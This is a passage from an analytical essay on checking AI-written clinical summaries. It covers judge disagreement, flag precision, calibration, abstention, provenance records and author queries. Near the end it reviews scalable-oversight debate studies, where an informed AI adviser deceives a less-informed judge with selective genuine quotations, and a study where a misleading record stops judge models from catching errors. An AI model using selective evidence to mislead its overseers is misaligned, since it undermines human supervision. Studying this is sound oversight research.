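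Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) met the same difficulty outside medicine in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*. They audited Reddit Answers, a search tool that summarizes users' comments and links to the ones it draws on. They used two automated verifiers to check whether the linked comments supported the claims in the summaries. Both verifiers found claims they could not trace to the linked comments, but they disagreed so much that Goyal and colleagues would not treat either one's rate of unsupported claims as a precise estimate.

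Human judgments are not much more consistent. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in medical documents were genuine, and their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, was only 0.24. A rate of unsupported claims is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which instruction and model produced it, and two published rates can differ severalfold even if the texts do not differ.

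### How much inference to accept

The hardest choice in writing these instructions is how to label a claim that the evidence implies, more or less, but does not state. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) tested two answers on notes that a language model had written from 100 transcripts of medical consultations. One judge followed a literal instruction and counted anything the transcript did not directly state as hallucinated. The other accepted paraphrases, equivalent drug names and any inference a trained clinician would reasonably draw.

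The literal judge put the average hallucination rate at 35.2 percent. The judge that accepted inference put it at 9.1 percent, close to the human annotators' 10.4 percent.

Many of the literal judge's flags were mistakes. It flagged "nausea without emesis" because nobody had used the word "emesis", though the patient had reported nausea but no vomiting. It flagged lisinopril because the patient had used the drug's brand name, Zestril. It also flagged a diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease that the doctor had not named. The patient had burning stomach pain after months of daily ibuprofen, and the doctor had stopped the ibuprofen and ordered a test for the bacterium that causes ulcers. A doctor who wrote "peptic ulcer disease" in that note would be recording the reasoning behind the visit. Vachhani and colleagues worry that models trained to avoid such flags will stop drawing inferences that a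 useful note needs.

The drop from 35.2 to 9.1 percent combines the effects of the instruction and two other changes. Unlike the literal judge, the judge that accepted inference received entries from medical reference databases and compared each claim with facts from every section of the note. The judge and the annotators could also have flagged different claims even though their averages were similar. The researchers work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software and so has an interest in lower hallucination rates.

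In their worked example, the note about the man with stomach pain describes him as "alert, in no acute distress". The judge accepted this as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs. It also accepted a plan to consider a specialist referral if the symptoms persisted, because guidelines recommend it, although the doctor had not mentioned one. The note may therefore record an observation that nobody made and a plan that the doctor never had.

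AI scribes do make this kind of error. Fox and colleagues found that two of the three products documented physical examinations for telephone consultations, where no examination was possible. Normal findings are the most plausible thing to invent, so a judge that accepts stock phrases could easily pass them.

The same sample note gives the patient's age as 54 and his smoking history as 15 pack-years (packs per day multiplied by years of smoking). In the transcript, he says only that he smoked for about fifteen years, and nobody mentions his age. The doctor was looking at his chart during the visit, and in a real clinic a scribe with access to the chart could have copied the age from it. The model could also have made it up. In Fox and colleagues' audit, the products had no patient records and often supplied names and sexes that nobody had stated. When the researchers excluded invented identities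 and dates, which a record might have prevented, the share of notes with an error fell from 31.3 to 24.8 percent.

It would make sense to accept different amounts of inference for different kinds of claim. A judge can look up whether Zestril is lisinopril. A diagnosis is a conclusion, and a later reader can compare it with the symptoms and disagree. An examination finding, an age or a dose is a report of something that somebody observed, measured or decided, and its being normal is poor evidence that anybody did so. Vachhani and colleagues require a basis in the transcript for medications, doses, procedures and tests, but they exempt routine examination findings, which looks like a mistake.

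Even a good rule for which inferences to accept would not help a judge verify what only the writer knows. A literal judge would flag the doctor's sentence saying that the man with the bruised hip had fallen. A judge that accepts reasonable inferences might pass it, since falls often cause bruised hips, but it would pass an invented fall just as readily.

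## What a flag is worth: error rates, calibration and abstention

A checker that flags the doctor's sentence about the fall is right that the notes don't support it, but the sentence is still true. A reader who sees the flag mostly wants to know how likely the sentence is to be false. That depends on the judge model's skill, but it can depend even more on who wrote the text.

### One hundred claims before and after editing

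Suppose a text contains *S* claims that the record supports, *T* true claims outside the evidence and *F* false claims outside it. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every supported claim is true and that the record contradicts nothing in the text. A perfect judge of support flags everything outside the evidence. If a weaker judge also wrongly flags a fraction *e* of the supported claims, then

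share of flags that mark real errors = *F* / (*T* + *F* + *e* × *S*)

In an invented example, a machine draft makes 100 claims, of which 92 are supported, 2 are true but outside the evidence, and 6 are false. A doctor then cuts 24 supported claims and 2 false ones, and adds 26 true claims that the record doesn't mention.

| | Machine draft | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 92 | 68 |
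| True claims outside the evidence | 2 | 28 |
| False claims outside the evidence | 6 | 4 |
| Flags from a perfect judge | 8 | 32 |
| Share of those that mark errors | 75% | 12.5% |
| Flags from a judge that also flags 5% of supported claims | 12.6 | 35.4 |
| Share of those that mark errors | 48% | 11% |

The edited text is more accurate, with 96 true claims instead of 94, but the perfect judge raises four times as many flags on it, and only one in eight of those flags marks an error.

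Replacing the weaker judge with the perfect one raises the share of useful flags from 48 to 75 percent on the draft, but only from 11 to 12.5 percent on the edited text. A better judge model therefore helps most when the writer knew no more than the checker.

Few doctors would add 26 facts to a draft, but even three would matter because there are so few errors to find. If the doctor removed two false claims and added three true ones that the checker flagged, the share of flags marking real errors would drop from 75 to 44 percent (4 of 9).

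The false-alarm rate *e* depends on the judge's instructions as well as its skill, and it is hard to measure. Seo and colleagues found wrong labels on 117 of their 1,749 benchmark examples (6.7 percent), not counting the ambiguous examples they set aside. Even a perfect checker would appear to make mistakes on data like that.

### The limit on claims outside the evidence

Consider a group of claims that the evidence leaves equally open, such as true and invented sentences about falls that the notes don't mention. If nothing the judge receives distinguishes the true claims from the false ones, it has to treat them alike. Let *p* be the fraction that are true. A judge that passes them all is wrong about 1 − *p* of them, and one that flags them all is wrong about *p*. If it flags a random fraction *q*, its expected error is *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*), which lies between the two. So

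error on these claims ≥ the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*

In the machine draft, 2 of the 8 claims outside the evidence are true, so *p* is 0.25 and the judge makes the fewest mistakes by flagging them all. In the edited text, *p* is 0.875, so the judge makes the fewest mistakes by flagging none, though it would then miss all four false claims.

Making the fewest mistakes may not do the least harm. Suppose that missing an error costs *M* and that making someone check a true claim costs *C*. Flagging the whole group is worthwhile if

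*M* / *C* > *p* / (1 − *p*)

The right-hand side is one third for the draft and 7 for the edited text. Missing a wrong drug dose could easily be worse than making seven unnecessary checks, while missing a wrong arrival time probably would not be.

A checker can be well calibrated even when it can't tell which of these claims are false. If it gives each of the 32 claims a 12.5 percent chance of being false, and 4 of them are, its scores are well calibrated but don't help anyone find those 4.

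### Signals that could break the tie

An extra signal helps if it splits the group into parts with different values of *p*. In the example, knowing who wrote each claim does this. The doctor's 26 additions are all true, while 4 of the model's 6 unsupported claims are false. A checker that flagged only the model's unsupported claims would raise 6 flags instead of 32 and still catch every error.

However, this rule would also pass the doctor's mistakes. If the daughter had mixed up the dates, nobody would check the sentence about the fall. A model's invention could also go unchecked if the doctor reworded it and the software attributed it to the doctor. Judge models may also favour some authors for bad reasons. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes "family bias", in which a judge prefers answers from its own model family regardless of quality.

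Plausibility is a weaker signal because language models tend to invent plausible details, while a doctor may add unusual ones. Some detectors seem to respond to fluency instead of truth. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, tested one that checks whether one text follows from another (entailment). Almost three quarters of that detector's scores were between 0.9 and 1.0, whether or not the text was correct.

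A judge's own knowledge of general facts can be very good. Without searching, GPT-5.4 correctly judged 96.8 percent of 95 claims about subjects such as science, history and medicine in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026). Such knowledge could help a judge recognise an impossible dose, but it could not settle one patient's history, and a judge that trusts it too much may overrule the patient's record.

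### Thresholds set on machine drafts

Many checkers give each claim an error score, and someone has to choose the score above which the checker flags a claim. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, 75 percent of the claims scored at 75 percent are wrong. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between scores and actual error rates. *HalluScan* reports values of 0.083, 0.368 and 0.372 for three detectors. When one of them gave scores between 0.05 and 0.20, the actual hallucination rate was between 39 and 69 percent. The best-calibrated detector ranked fourth of six at separating hallucinations from correct text, so good calibration does not guarantee good detection.

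In the invented example, a developer who calibrates on machine drafts will learn that an unsupported claim has a 75 percent chance of being wrong, but in the edited text the chance is 12.5 percent. Adjusting for the overall error rate, which fell from 6 to 4 percent, would only lower the estimate to 66 percent. Most of the drop comes from the increase in true claims that lack support, from 2 of 94 in the draft to 28 of 96 after editing.

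Pooling the two kinds of text doesn't solve this either. Together, the draft and the edited version have 40 claims outside the evidence, and 10 of them are false. A score of 25 percent is then right on average, but it is far too low for the draft and twice what it should be for the edited text.

#### What happens when the writer changes

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well the threshold used in conformal filtering carries over from one writer to another. Conformal filtering deletes claims that score below the threshold. For each answer in a calibration set, the method finds the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is true. It then picks a threshold high enough for, say, 90 percent of those answers, with a small correction for sample size. If new answers come from the same distribution, at least 90 percent of them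 should contain no false claims after filtering.

When Chen and colleagues set the threshold using GPT-4's claims and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, factuality could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. Some scoring methods still met the target, but they deleted many true claims and did not meet it with every model.

In another test, they replaced a quarter of the true claims with plausible false ones. Factuality again fell below the target unless the calibration data also contained enough false claims. When it did, the filter met the target but left many more answers empty.

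Both tests show that a threshold can fail when the text changes. But the shift in the second test runs in the opposite direction to a doctor's edits, which mostly add true claims. A threshold set on machine drafts is therefore more likely to delete true claims from an edited summary than to let extra errors through. In the example, it would remove 28 true claims along with 4 false ones.

#### Calibrating by author

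One remedy is to calibrate separately for claims a person wrote and claims a model wrote. This has to be done claim by claim, because an edited summary contains both kinds. A low score on a model's claim would then mean the claim is probably wrong, while the same score on a doctor's claim would mean the record probably doesn't cover it.

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate threshold for each group, such as each type of medical question. This guarantees the target within every group, whereas a single threshold guarantees it only on average across groups. Groups with few calibration examples get more conservative thresholds and lose more true claims. That could be a problem for doctors' additions, since somebody would have to find out which ones were true before they could be used as calibration examples.

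*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* gives a way to measure the gain from separate calibration. It defines a judge's bias on a group as the largest gap, across bands of confidence, between the judge's average score and the actual frequency. By that definition, the pooled score of 25 percent has a bias of 50 points on the draft and 12.5 points on the edited text. The paper also proves that telling the calibrator which group a case belongs to removes the part of the error that comes from having to infer the group. Its experiments are about which of two answers people prefer, so they don't show how large the gain would be in fact-checking.

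When nobody knows whether a person or a model wrote each claim, a calibration method might adapt to the mix. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested such a method on hallucination detection. Standard calibration roughly reached its target share of hallucinations caught, but its results varied more than the adaptive method's. None of these studies grouped claims by whether a person or a model wrote them, so the benefit for edited notes is still a prediction.

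### An audit of 606 flags

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, checked by hand how often a checker's flags were right. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about four European cardiology guidelines from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each general claim with five retrieved passages and labelled it supported, refuted or, if evidence was missing, unverifiable. Only refuted claims counted as flags. The checker raised 606 flags across four search set-ups, each run three times.

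| What the audit found | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agreed with the guideline and the checker was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| Another source supported the claim, and the guideline did not contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| The claim followed a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Fewer than half the flags marked real hallucinations. The 50 flags in the third row are most like the one on the doctor's sentence about the fall, because the claims were correct but the evidence didn't cover them. The version mismatches are similar, since the model had learned from a document the checker didn't have. A machine writer can therefore have information its checker lacks. But most of the false alarms here occurred because the checker misjudged passages it did have, and a better judge could help with those.

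#### Which flags to trust

The 606 flags covered 160 distinct claims, and only 59 of those (37 percent) were hallucinations. Agreement between searches is useful evidence, since 56 percent of the claims flagged under all four search set-ups were hallucinations, compared with 26 percent of those flagged under only one.

A second judge helped less. GPT-5.4 refuted 234 of the 284 real hallucinations, but also 113 of the 235 claims that the checker had wrongly flagged. If a flag required both judges to refute the claim, 61 percent of flags would be right, but 50 real hallucinations would be missed. Some of those 113 claims may be wrong, because the team's clinician confirmed the suspected hallucinations but apparently not the other labels.

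The clinician also reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted, without seeing either model's verdict, and found five errors. All were small deviations, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. After weighting the sample, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2 percent of accepted claims were wrong (confidence interval 0.7 to 6.7 percent). The second judge's disagreement was more informative here, since three of the 11 accepted claims it disputed were wrong, compared with two of the other 89.

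#### When software acts on a false flag

The system also had GPT-5.4 rewrite flagged claims up to three times, which did more good than harm. The rewrites corrected 38 of the 59 hallucinated claims, and only 32 of the 1,920 final answers contained a claim that the checker still refuted and the audit found to be wrong.

But of the 75 distinct claims that the checker had wrongly flagged, 15 were correct before rewriting and wrong after it. Rewriting also introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors among the claims still refuted in the final answers. The doctor's warfarin correction would face the same risk.

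### Training a summariser on unreliable flags

Flags can be useful even when most of them are wrong, as long as nobody acts on them individually. Liu and colleagues used such flags to train their summariser, in a method called VERI-DPO. Their verifier, a medical model with 8 billion parameters, scores each claim for VeriFact's three labels. They count a claim as a high-margin flag if its adjusted score for Not Supported exceeds the other two by more than 0.8.

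In the development data, about 8 percent of claims were Not Supported. High-margin flags were right about 29 percent of the time and caught about 18 percent of those claims. Out of 1,000 claims, the verifier would flag about 50, and about 14 of those flags would be correct. That is 3.6 times as accurate as picking claims at random, but a flag would still be a poor reason to tell a doctor that a sentence is wrong.

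Liu and colleagues therefore compared whole summaries. For each prompt, the original model wrote eight candidates, and the verifier counted the claims under each label. Each candidate then received a score:

score = Supported − 3 × Not Supported − 0.5 × Not Addressed + 0.25 × (number of claims, up to 12) − penalties for repetition and boilerplate

The penalty for a Not Supported claim, which appears to conflict with the evidence, is six times the penalty for a Not Addressed claim, which the evidence does not address. The reward for up to 12 claims discourages the model from writing less to avoid errors.

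The researchers kept a pair of summaries only if their scores differed by at least 2 and their claim counts by no more than 6. The worse summary needed at least one high-margin flag, and the better one could have at most one. They then trained the model on 1,513 such pairs to make the better summary more likely. The table shows how often two judges labelled the summaries' claims Not Supported before and after training.

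| Test set and judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 20 patients, the verifier used for training | 10.7% | 1.9% |
| 20 patients, GPT-4o | 11.6% | 6.4% |
| 1,000 patients from a later database, the verifier used for training | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 patients from a later database, GPT-4o | 11.2% | 10.2% |

On the first test, the drop was larger when measured by the verifier that had chosen the training pairs, so part of it is probably specific to that verifier. On the larger test, the improvement measured by GPT-4o was only about one point. But two researchers compared 50 pairs of summaries from the first test without knowing which model had written which, and they preferred the trained model's summary for factual faithfulness in 56 of their 100 judgements and the original model's in 18.

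The safeguards against saying less seem to have worked. On the first test, the trained model's summaries were longer and contained more supported claims. When Liu and colleagues removed the safeguards, the preferred summaries in the training pairs averaged 1.6 fewer claims than the rejected ones. Models trained on those pairs repeated themselves about five times as much as models trained with the safeguards.

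Penalizing claims marked Not Addressed makes sense for a model that has only the notes to work from. But the same penalty would lower the score of an editor who knows more than the notes contain. In the example of 100 claims, the score would fall from 91 to 55 after the doctor's edits, even though the edits made the text more accurate.

### When a checker declines to answer

A checker can also abstain, which is the right response to a claim outside the evidence and avoids calling a true statement false. But abstaining doesn't show whether the claim is true. In the edited summary, someone would still have to look into 32 claims or leave four errors in place.

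Yang tested a version of GPT-5.4 that could search the web and scholarly papers, run code, and answer "uncertain". It gave a verdict on 89 of the 95 claims and got 87 right. A simpler version, which searched the web and had to give a verdict on every claim, got 93 of 95 right. Both made two errors, so abstaining on six claims brought no visible benefit. Three of those six claims were true and three were false, as one would expect if the evidence left them open, but six claims are too few to show much.

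Abstention helps more when the checker makes many errors and can rank them. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, scored each sentence of a machine-written clinical summary by how strongly the model had attended to particular parts of the source while writing it. For one medical model, withholding the lowest-scoring 20 percent of sentences raised the share that were supported from 61.7 to 72.6 percent, which implies that about 16 of every 20 withheld sentences lacked full support. The scores were much less informative for a general-purpose model. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged which sentences were supported, so its mistakes affect these figures.

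The method would be hard to apply to edited notes, because a sentence that a doctor typed has no such score. Software could compute one by running the sentence through the model, but a true fact missing from the source would probably score as badly as an invented one.

A checker can still be too inaccurate to use even after it withholds its doubtful verdicts. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested six models on scientific claims. After the system withheld the least confident fifth of its verdicts, about half of the rest were still wrong.

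Checkers also abstain when they have all the evidence they need. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* examined 34 claims that a checker had labelled "not enough information" although annotators had found evidence that settled them. The system's judge had complete evidence for 33 of these claims. It abstained on 15 of the 33, and on the other 18 it gave a verdict that the system's validation rules overturned.

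One claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions. The judge found a sentence that refuted this and reasoned correctly, but entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no supporting passage was found. Researchers had deliberately made the evidence easy to find in this test, so the proportions would differ elsewhere. But an abstention could mean that the writer knew more than the checker, or that the checker failed.

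### What false flags cost readers

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2023) shows how a wrong flag can mislead the public. In the experiment, 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT 3.5, now long obsolete, called 18 of the 20 false headlines false, but of the 20 true ones, it called 4 false and was unsure about 13.

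So 18 of its 22 "false" verdicts (82 percent) were right, a much better rate than in the cardiology audit, but seeing its verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Belief in the four true headlines it labeled false fell by 12.75 percentage points. Belief in the false headlines it labeled uncertain rose by 9.12 points, although there were only two of them. Fact-checks by people did help, mainly by increasing belief in true headlines.

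Clinicians who review a summary know much more about the subject than those participants did, and for them the main drawback of flags may be the time it takes to check them. At the VeriFact clinicians' pace of two and a half minutes per label, someone who didn't know the patient would need 80 minutes to check the 32 flags on the edited summary, and would often find nothing in the notes to confirm or contradict the flagged claim. The doctor who made the additions could settle most of those flags in seconds.

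## Giving the checker access to what the writer knew

The doctor can settle those flags quickly because they remember where each fact came from. A checker with some of this knowledge could confirm true claims that even a perfect judge model would otherwise have to flag. Software can capture this knowledge during the consultation, while the author writes, or afterwards by asking them.

### New evidence or a second attempt

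Asking a judge model to reconsider takes less work than finding new evidence. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) compared the two on artificial puzzles. Each puzzle listed five candidates in a table with one value missing. The model could look the value up, and its instructions defined a missing value as "unknown". In 33 of 512 responses, Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, gave a definite answer without looking the value up, even though it could have changed the answer.

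Bronder restarted each of the 33 conversations from that point and supplied a lookup result. In all 33, the model withdrew its answer when the result ruled it out and kept it when the result confirmed it. A result with the same format and length but no information never changed the answer.

In another experiment, a simple program tried every possible value for the missing information and flagged any definite answer that depended on it. It flagged 21 answers, of which 10 were wrong and 11 were right by luck. The program could not distinguish between the two groups, but looking up the missing value corrected all 10 wrong answers and left the other 11 unchanged. A flag on the doctor's sentence about the fall should likewise prompt someone to find evidence before anyone rewrites the sentence.

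The puzzles were much easier than a hospital note, because a single lookup always returned the correct missing value. A second model, Gemma 4, looked up the value every time and never made the error.

### Recording who wrote what

A provenance record logs who or what wrote each part of a text, and ideally from which source. The simplest kind keeps successive versions. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* reports a 2025 trial at St Vincent's Hospital in Melbourne that collected the transcript, the uncorrected AI draft and the doctor's final note for each visit. Comparing the draft with the final note shows what the doctor changed, but not why, and takes the doctor no extra time.

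A writing tool can log more. The editor in *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) records each request for an AI suggestion, the text it inserted, whether the writer accepted it, and what was typed next. Suppose a model writes "pain in his left hip", the doctor changes "left" to "right", and the model then polishes the whole sentence. A log that labels each sentence by its latest author would mark this one as machine-written, even though the doctor supplied its most important word. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) argues that a label of "human" or "AI" can't account for a passage revised several times, and proposes tracing changes word by word.

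How a text was reviewed matters as well as who wrote it. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) would record separately what happened to the wording, how the text was produced and how it was reviewed. The record would then distinguish a machine-written paragraph that an expert has checked line by line from one that nobody has read.

Software has to collect all this during writing. *Who Asked for This?* cites research finding that people later misremember which ideas and text were theirs, especially after working with AI. *Humanly* (2026) points out that an AI-text detector can't tell from the finished text alone whether a model polished a person's draft or a person edited a model's.

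Logs can also be wrong or incomplete. If a doctor pastes in a paragraph from a chatbot in another window, the log may list the doctor as its author. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered the log since it was signed, but as *Who Wrote This?* (2026) notes, it doesn't establish that the recorded history is true or complete. Even a perfect log would show only that the doctor typed the sentence about the fall. A checker can use the log mainly to identify whom to ask and to find unsupported claims that no person wrote.

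### Attaching a source to each claim

Software can automatically link machine-written text to its sources. The attention scores that Yan and colleagues used to withhold doubtful sentences also show which parts of the source the model drew on. Their method matches each word the model writes to the source sentence that received the most attention. If enough words in a new sentence match the same source sentence, the method cites that source sentence. The citations had F1 scores above 92 percent on radiology reports and 88 percent on medical dialogues.

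A checker could start from the cited passage instead of searching the whole record, which would avoid some of the search failures described earlier. It would still have to compare the claim with the passage, because a model can attend to the right passage and misread it.

Another approach is to require a source before adding a claim. When Hossain and colleagues had models restore missing content to therapy notes, each checklist item came with up to two quotes from the transcript, and the model had to cite the ones that supported its addition. A checker can then verify the additions against the transcript, but they are limited to what someone said aloud, which excludes more than half of what the therapists wrote.

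When a doctor adds a fact, usually only the doctor can say where it came from, perhaps with a link to a blood result or a few words such as "daughter, in person". Some evidence suggests that a source makes a large difference to a judge model. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) tested a system that decides which claims from a stream a language model should learn. Its small judge models accepted most of the true new facts that came with a source, but none that came without one.

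Letting claims with sources bypass the judge more than doubled what the system learned, and no lies got in that way. In hospital software, however, the checker should open the source and compare it with the claim, because a busy doctor could easily link the wrong blood test.

### How magazines check a writer's claims

Magazines with their own checking departments, such as *The New Yorker*, have long had writers give the checker their notes, recordings, documents and contact details for the people they interviewed. The checker then goes through the article fact by fact, reading the documents and phoning the sources.

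The phone calls make this more than a review of the writer's notes. Notes can show that the writer recorded a source accurately, but only the source can say that the writer misunderstood. A checker who worked this way on the discharge summary would ask the doctor where the report of the fall came from, and then call the daughter. If asked again when her father fell, she might realise she had given the wrong date.

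Hospital staff could not phone relatives about every sentence, but software could do much of the document work and leave staff to call about the few claims that affect treatment and rest on one person's word.

### Putting questions to the author

Hospital documentation specialists send doctors "provider queries" when a note lacks a detail needed for accuracy or billing. Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, tried to automate these queries at Amazon.

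They first examined what AI drafts had left out in 3,000 real primary-care visits. A language model judged that a short question to the clinician could have supplied about 47 percent of the missing facts, mostly examination findings that nobody had spoken aloud. Another 33 percent were in the patient's chart, and 15 percent were in the transcript.

Their system drafts a note, asks a question of at most 20 words, receives an answer of at most five, and updates the note. It can repeat the question and update several times. The "clinician" answering was a language model that could see the finished reference note. Even so, allowing five questions raised the share of reference facts in the notes only from 46.9 to 48.8 percent. When the researchers gave the system the reference note itself, the share reached 97.4 percent, so the system could use the missing facts once it had them.

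The system asked roughly one question per visit about the notes, for a total of 9,088 across three runs of 3,000 visits each. The runs allowed one, three and five questions per visit. The system had instructions to stop if the draft already covered the transcript, and it lacked the same information as the draft. If a doctor silently examined a knee, the transcript may contain no hint that a finding is missing, so the system has no reason to ask about it.

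Questions about unsupported claims should be easier to choose, because the claim is already in the text. The software could ask the doctor, "How do you know that the patient fell at home?" rather than "Did the patient fall at home?", which invites a quick yes. Nobody has tested questions about unsupported claims, and Cohen and colleagues tested only questions about missing content.

About 9 percent of the 21,309 questions analysed, including those about billing codes, made the result worse. In 39 percent of these harmful cases, the question asked about something already settled. In another 40 percent, the answer added nothing but the software rewrote the text anyway. Any such system should avoid both errors, and the second has a simple fix, which is to leave the text alone unless the answer contains something new.

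A real doctor would also be less reliable than a simulated one that has the answers in front of it. Cohen and colleagues did not measure how long real clinicians would take to answer or how often they would ignore the questions. Queries already burden doctors, so a checker that asked about every trivial addition would soon get careless answers.

### Recording more of the consultation

A camera may capture the missing facts if they were visible. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, tested this on medication histories. Ten pharmacists acted out 110 interviews. The one playing the clinician wore camera glasses, and the one playing the patient showed the medicine packages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then filled in a form from each recording. The researchers used 10 recordings to refine the instructions and 100 for the test.

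With video, the model got 98 percent of 2,160 entries right, compared with 81 percent from audio alone. The difference was greatest for the strength and form of each medicine, where accuracy rose from 28 to 97 percent, because people rarely read a whole label aloud. Omissions fell from 358 to 10. The audio figures might improve with instructions written for audio, because the researchers had refined theirs on video.

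Video did much less to prevent wrong entries. They fell from 52 to 36, which could be due to chance. In one, the model recorded a 145 mg tablet as 160 mg. In another, it wrote "nil known" for a patient who was allergic to prawns. These errors matter more to a fact-checker than omissions do, because it doesn't look for omissions.

The scribe also saved a transcript and screenshots of the labels, and reviewers could use them to resolve all 10 omissions. A checker could use the same material to verify a dose that a doctor had added. But the screenshots show only what was in front of the camera, so a full bottle of warfarin on the patient's bedside table would seem to confirm that he takes it, even if he stopped last month.

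Menz and colleagues warn that patients may feel uncomfortable on camera or withhold sensitive information. If patients withhold information, wider recording could leave the doctor as well as the checker knowing less. The researchers suggest still images of relevant items as an alternative to continuous video. A photograph of a medicine label would provide evidence of the dose without recording the patient's body or home.

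### When an informed party chooses what to show

For privacy reasons, a checker often sees only extracts, which someone who knows the whole story has to choose. AI oversight researchers have studied a version of this problem because they want people to be able to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave human judges a question about a science-fiction story they could not read. In one set-up, two debaters who had the story argued for opposite answers. In the other, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Debaters and advisers could quote short passages from the story, which the software marked as genuine.

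Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of the debates and 74 percent of the sessions with one adviser. The researchers estimated the best achievable score at about 92.5 percent, because some questions were flawed. Judges in the debates came fairly close to this after seeing an average of only 3.5 percent of the story. A judge can therefore learn a lot from a few well-chosen extracts when an informed opponent can challenge the selection.

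Genuine quotations could still mislead the judge when an adviser had no opponent. Advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time, even though advisers overall quoted more of the story per round than debaters did. In 52 percent of the single-adviser sessions that ended in a wrong judgement, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the adviser.

Two later experiments replaced the human judges with language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), software verified each quotation by searching the story for the same words, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) were told not to trust quotations that failed this test. The test catches invented quotations, but not real ones that stop just before a sentence that changes their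 meaning.

Debate seems to help less when nobody hides a text from the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges improved from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

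These results fit the idea that debate works mainly by giving the judge facts it lacks. They don't prove it, because the questions and judges also differed between the experiments.

A doctor who vouches for a sentence is like the single adviser. Doctors seldom have a reason to deceive, so the 40 percent figure is a poor guide to how often they would mislead a checker. But a doctor who is sincerely wrong will also tend to pick evidence that fits their view, and the checker has no opponent to point out what is missing. A nurse or pharmacist who also knows the patient could do this.

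Informed models can help a weaker judge without arguing against each other. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), they work together to reduce their disagreement to a point that the judge can verify, which raised the judge's accuracy by 12.9 percent on average. Similarly, a doctor and a pharmacist who disagreed about a patient's warfarin could agree to check when the patient last collected a prescription.

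### Shared sources and shared errors

The more a checker relies on the writer's own sources, the more of the writer's mistakes it will accept. If both use the same outdated medication list, the checker's agreement about the warfarin adds almost no evidence that the claim is correct.

Extra material can also stop a judge from using evidence it already has. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judge models whether an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. The judges had the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, which were usually enough to tell. The researchers then added a line from an official-looking record that wrongly listed the old standard as still in force, because the entry for its replacement was missing. The table shows how many of 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

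| Judge | Documents alone | With the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. Presenting it as an unverified note, or warning that the record was incomplete, led the first three judges to catch most of the errors they had stopped catching. They also went back to wrongly flagging standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

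One precaution is to run the check twice, first against the independent evidence and then with the writer's material added. If a claim changes from contradicted to supported on the second run, a person should review it. This doubles the computing cost, which is probably small compared with the cost of a doctor's time.

#### What an attestation can establish

When no document exists, the author can sign a statement that the claim is true and say how they know. This testimony shows who takes responsibility for the claim and gives later readers somebody to ask, but the checker has verified nothing. An attested claim needs its own label, because if the software marked it Supported, a doctor could change any flagged claim to Supported just by signing for it.

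The label should stay with the claim when the note enters the record, so that later checkers don't count the doctor's word as independent evidence. The software should also have the doctor give a reason, since "his daughter told me" is much more informative than a ticked box. Some reasons will have to stay vague, because a patient may have told the doctor something in confidence that does not belong in a shared record.

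### One edited note, step by step

The patient who fell can show how these parts might fit together. Suppose a model drafts his discharge summary from the hospital's notes, and the doctor edits one passage to read:

"He fell at home two days before admission and came in with pain in his right hip. Bruising explains the pain, and an X-ray showed no fracture. His haemoglobin was 11.2. He stopped taking warfarin last month. He lives alone."

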